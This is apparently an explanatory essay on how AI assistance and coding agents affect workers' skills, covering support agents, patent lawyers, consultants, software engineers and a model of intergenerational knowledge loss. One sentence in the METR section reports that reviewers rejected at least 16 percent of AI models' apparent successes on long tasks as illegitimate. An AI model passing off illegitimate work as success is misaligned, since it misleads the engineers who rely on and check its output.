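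The answer matters more as AI gets better at drafting. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former company lawyers from Google and Meta say that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to those written by people. Law firms may soon need juniors mainly to check applications rather than write them, but the juniors showed no average gain in checking.

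### Less-educated adults and management consultants

In other experiments, AI helped people do work they would have found difficult alone. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant. Some had only finished high school, and others had further education.

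Cruces and colleagues found that the more educated group outperformed the less educated group by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by 0.139 with it, about a quarter as much. But the more educated group was also ahead in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had not removed the underlying difference in skill.

Contractor and Reyes describe the same experiment more favourably, saying the less educated adults kept some of their gains. Both descriptions can be true, because people can improve and still be behind others.

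People who used the assistant heavily did well on the original task however much effort they made. Cruces and colleagues found that heavy users did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also kept working hard on the original task. This fits the evidence that people learn more when AI does not replace their own thinking. But participants chose how hard to work, and those who worked harder on the original task may also have worked harder on the follow-up.

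Wiles and colleagues found a less encouraging result with management consultants. AI enabled the consultants to do data-science tasks outside their usual expertise, but they lost this ability when they lost access to AI. They had not been data scientists before, so they had failed to learn a new skill rather than lost an existing one.

AI can also lead consultants to make mistakes without affecting their skills. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks. On a problem the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, those with AI were 19 percent less likely to find the correct solution. The experiment measured their judgment while they were using AI, not what they could do afterwards, so they may still have been able to solve the problem by themselves.

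### What people did with the AI's output

Tsipursky suggests that AI's effect on skill depends on what people have to do with its advice and what feedback they then get. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer responds and can apply what they learned in the next chat, while a student who copies a full solution misses the practice.

| Group | What they did with the AI's output | Feedback on the result | Later work without AI |
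|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents who followed many suggestions | Sent or adapted them | The customer's reply, usually within minutes | Faster |
| Support agents who ignored many suggestions | Wrote more of their own replies | The customer's reply to their own wording | No faster |
| Senior patent lawyers | Probably checked and revised it | Comments from the tool, but the patent office's response only much later | Better at reviewing |
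| Junior patent lawyers | Probably accepted more of it | The same as for seniors | No average change |
| Turkish students with GPT Base | Often copied it | Little beyond the answer | Worse |

As Tsipursky acknowledges, this explanation is only a hypothesis, because the studies did not randomly vary these conditions. The studies also differed in their tasks, participants, AI systems and tests. A chatbot's solution to a mathematics problem might teach less than a suggested reply to a customer simply because mathematics is harder to learn from examples.

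Some results do not fit the hypothesis well. The senior lawyers seem to have gained even though they waited a long time to learn whether a patent office would accept their claims. People who read an AI-written cover letter learned from it with no feedback at all. The developers who learned Trio with AI could see straight away whether their code worked, yet they learned less than those without AI. Quick feedback therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. It may help mainly when people have made their own choice and the feedback shows whether it was a good one.

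Support chats would be a good place to test this. A company could randomly assign some agents an assistant that sends a reply with one click, and others an assistant that gives the same advice but leaves the wording to them. Both groups would get the same reactions from customers. If the second group did better when the assistant was off, that would mean agents learn partly by writing replies, not only by seeing how customers respond.

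### Short studies of a few jobs

These studies cover only a few kinds of work, and each used an indirect measure of skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how quickly agents finished chats, Autor and colleagues measured how well lawyers corrected one document, and Cruces and colleagues used a single follow-up exercise. A support agent also needs to solve unfamiliar problems, and a patent lawyer needs to question inventors and negotiate with patent examiners, so workers could gain one of these skills and lose another.

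None of the studies is a good test of skill decay. The test of senior lawyers comes closest, but it measured reviewing, which they probably kept doing throughout the experiment.

The support data cover about five months after agents got the assistant, and the patent experiment lasted about three. By one industry estimate, 60 percent of support agents leave each year, so five months is a large part of many agents' time in the job. But patent lawyers need years of supervised practice to learn to write good claims, so three months is too short to show how skilled a junior who drafts with AI from the start will become.

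## Software engineers who delegate whole tasks to AI agents

Software engineers increasingly hand whole tasks to an AI agent, which reads the existing code, writes a change, runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes. The engineer may look only at the result. The support agents and patent lawyers got suggestions and drafts from AI but still handled each chat or application themselves. Most experiments on AI and skill used chat assistants, as the Trio experiment did, so they may understate how much practice an engineer can now skip.

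METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR estimated some models would probably complete tasks of 16 hours or more half the time, and tasks of 3 to 4 hours 80 percent of the time. But on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes as illegitimate. An engineer who delegates a day's work therefore still has reason to check it.

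In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). One engineer there had not written a line of code for five months. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Other companies may be well behind. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025.

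Delegation has also spread beyond coding. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

### The practice that agents remove and add

An engineer who delegates a task does not write the code, run into errors or debug it. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers, and some said they also missed out on things they used to learn incidentally. When hunting for a bug, they used to read a lot of documentation and code unrelated to the fix, which taught them how the whole system worked. Now Claude takes them straight to the problem. One person used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions from memory, but now had to ask the AI.

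In exchange, engineers may get more practice at specifying what they want, designing systems and reviewing code. One estimated that their work had shifted by more than 70 percent towards reviewing and revising code. Some also took on work outside their specialty. An engineer who normally worked on parts of a program that users never see built a complex user interface, and told the surprised designers, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." This isn't evidence that the engineer learned to build interfaces.

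Writing precise instructions for an agent can be demanding, because the engineer has to decide what the program should do in unusual cases. An engineer who types one vague sentence leaves those decisions to the agent. Engineers may also hand over the design. Design or planning was involved in 1 percent of Anthropic's internal sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 and in 10 percent that August. Over the same period, the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 on average, and the number of messages people sent per session fell from about six to four.

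### Twice as much code for each reviewer

If engineers write little code, reviewing may be their main chance to stay in practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90 percent of them.

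Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company relied increasingly on AI to review the code as well.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests at first | Share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

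The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers therefore seem to have gained little extra practice at finding and explaining faults. However, they may have read some of the pull requests carefully before approving them without comment, and He and colleagues measured output and reviews, not skill.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so the company may have lost little by reviewing less closely. But this measure misses many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

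Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a different response in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer, included more comments and led to revisions more often. Reviewers may have got more practice, so the effect on their skills could depend on how a company handles the extra code.

The effect of reviewing could also depend on experience. Among the patent lawyers, only seniors seemed to gain. If the same is true of engineers, reviewing would help experienced engineers keep their skills but would be a poor substitute for the practice that beginners miss.

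### What workers say about their own skills

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. More than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

Opinions differed on how AI affects skills. One person said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," but added that the skills could come back and were no longer needed. Another did not worry much about erosion because AI let them test ideas, and so learn, more quickly. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they learned faster from Claude. Anthropic reports these views as quotations, so it is unclear how common each was.

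The survey was not anonymous, and employees were judging their own company's product, so they may have exaggerated its benefits. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond. Much has changed since the survey, when the best models available were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and engineers still wrote far more of the code.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported thinking more critically, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

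Al-Sibai (2025), in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, claims more than these results support. Participants reported how much they had thought about particular tasks, but the survey did not test how well they could think without AI. Someone can send a routine email without checking it and still be able to find the flaws in a contract. Lee and colleagues warn that automation can leave people "atrophied and unprepared", but they are applying Bainbridge's argument to AI and did not measure this effect.

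Health workers have similar fears. In a survey Lenharo cites, 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Surveys are good for learning what people delegate, what they have stopped practising and how they feel about it, but they are poor at measuring skill because people often misjudge their own learning and sometimes even their current performance. In an experiment by METR, experienced developers were 19 percent slower with AI, yet overestimated how much it helped them.

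None of these researchers tested how well heavy users of agents program without AI, so their results cannot show whether such people have become worse programmers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, September 2026) says that early studies of AI do not establish a persistent decline after people lose its help. This is a large gap in the evidence, since Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic (2026).

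A good study would test how well engineers debug unfamiliar code before they start using agents and again a year later, and compare them with engineers who kept writing their own code. Companies where AI already writes most of the code can no longer take the first measurement for most of their staff, but they could still test new recruits.

### Who gains now and who pays later

A company that gives a bug to an AI agent gets it fixed right away. If a junior engineer would have learned something from fixing it, the company also loses a little future skill, but that engineer may have left by the time the skill is needed. Emanuel and colleagues found that young engineers at a Fortune 500 company got more feedback when they sat near experienced coworkers. These young engineers later wrote better code, and other companies were more likely to poach them. An employer that trains people well therefore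 shares the benefit with its competitors.

The immediate gains from delegation can be large. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold. At Anthropic, staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, but estimates that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher could achieve. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

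*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a technology that raises output now can lower it for later generations. In the model, people are first novices and then experts. To produce anything, an expert needs a fixed amount of routine work done, by either machines or novices. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

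Novices have no savings, and they can't borrow against their future earnings because a lender couldn't verify or seize what they learn. The most they can offer a top expert in return for training is unpaid work.

In Ide's numerical example, there are as many novices as experts, and each expert at first needs 1.7 novices to work, so only the best 59 percent of experts can work. When machines take over more of the routine tasks, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and the best 83 percent can work. Nobody loses a job, but the average mentor is worse because some novices who would have learned from the best experts now learn from weaker ones.

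The model gives this formula for output after *t* generations, divided by what it would have been without the new machines:

*Output ratio = (m/h)^Δ × (n/n′)^(1−θ) × (n′/n)^(θt)*

Machines are *m/h* times as productive as novices, and *Δ* is the amount of work the machines take over from the novices on each expert's team. Each expert needs *n* novices before the change and *n′* after it. *θ* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

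Ide's example sets *m/h* to 2 and both *Δ* and *θ* to 0.5. The machines then raise output by 41 percent, and the additional experts who can work raise it by a further 19 percent, for a total of 68 percent. But growth falls from about 30 percent per generation to 10 percent, because the best experts pass on their skills to fewer people.

| Generations after the change | Output without new machines | Output with new machines | Ratio |
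|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.02 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 2.42 | 0.84 |

Judging by Ide's discount rate, a generation here probably lasts about ten years, so output with the machines would fall below output without them after about thirty years. At Ide's discount rate of 4 percent a year, total discounted output over all generations is about 18 percent lower with the machines, even before we subtract their cost.

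The best experts still replace novices with AI because they benefit immediately, and novices can't pay them enough to keep their places. The loss falls mainly on the novices who get weaker mentors and on the people those novices later train.

Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. Ide also assumes that novices learn everything their mentor knows, however much work the machines do, and that experts never lose skill, so the model leaves out the harm that most experiments on AI look for. On the other hand, if agents let senior engineers run more projects at once, those engineers may take on more juniors, and Ide shows that growth could then rise.

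Evidence on hiring is mixed. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell by 9 percent at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. But Johnston and Makridis found gains in jobs and wages for younger workers, and Humlum and Vestergaard found little effect on earnings in Denmark. This research does not yet show whether juniors have ended up with worse mentors.

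*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a loss to everyone who relies on shared knowledge. The Stone Center's summary of the paper, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), gives the example of an engineer who works out the cause of a rare bug. The engineer benefits mainly from fixing their own program, but a post about the bug on the forum Stack Overflow helps other people. If an agent supplies the fix, the engineer has less reason to understand the bug and may have nothing to post.

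In this model, very accurate AI advice can eventually destroy a community's general knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical appraisal, stresses that this happens only if people sharply reduce their own learning once AI meets their immediate needs. Mandatory training and AI that produces new knowledge both make a collapse less likely. The model supports permanently capping the accuracy of AI advice, which is a drastic remedy when the evidence of harm, such as declining activity on Stack Overflow, is only suggestive.

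### Skills that engineers may no longer need

Losing a skill does harm only if someone will need it. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand and wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. Most programmers today do neither, and software is not much worse for it. Some engineers at Anthropic see agents as the next step in this progression. One objected that people who talk about "getting rusty" assume coding will someday return to how it was before AI.

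The comparison between agents and compilers is weaker when engineers have to check the result. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules, so programmers rarely need to inspect its output. An agent has to guess whatever a request in ordinary English leaves open, and it may guess wrong. A security engineer at Anthropic called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it.

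Engineers don't necessarily need to keep every skill they had. Someone who has forgotten the exact syntax of a command can still notice that a design would expose customers' data. It is less clear whether people who have never built and debugged programs themselves can become good at judging designs. Automated reviewers may take over more of the checking, though someone would then have to judge whether those reviewers are reliable.

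Some engineers at Anthropic occasionally solve a problem without Claude to keep up their skills. That is probably easier for a senior engineer than for a junior one whose employer counts pull requests. The information scientist Kevin Crowston, quoted by Lenharo, hopes people will think about which skills they want to maintain and which they are willing to outsource, but workers may not be free to choose if their employer rewards only output.

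The engineer who expected lost skills to come back may well be right, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. But the accountants who lost their software were still rebuilding their skills about two years later. If an agent failed, a company might need its engineers' skills much sooner than that. Engineers who never learned to program without AI would have no such skills to relearn. One senior engineer at Anthropic, who had learned "the hard way", thought people earlier in their careers would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving instead of blindly accepting the AI's output.
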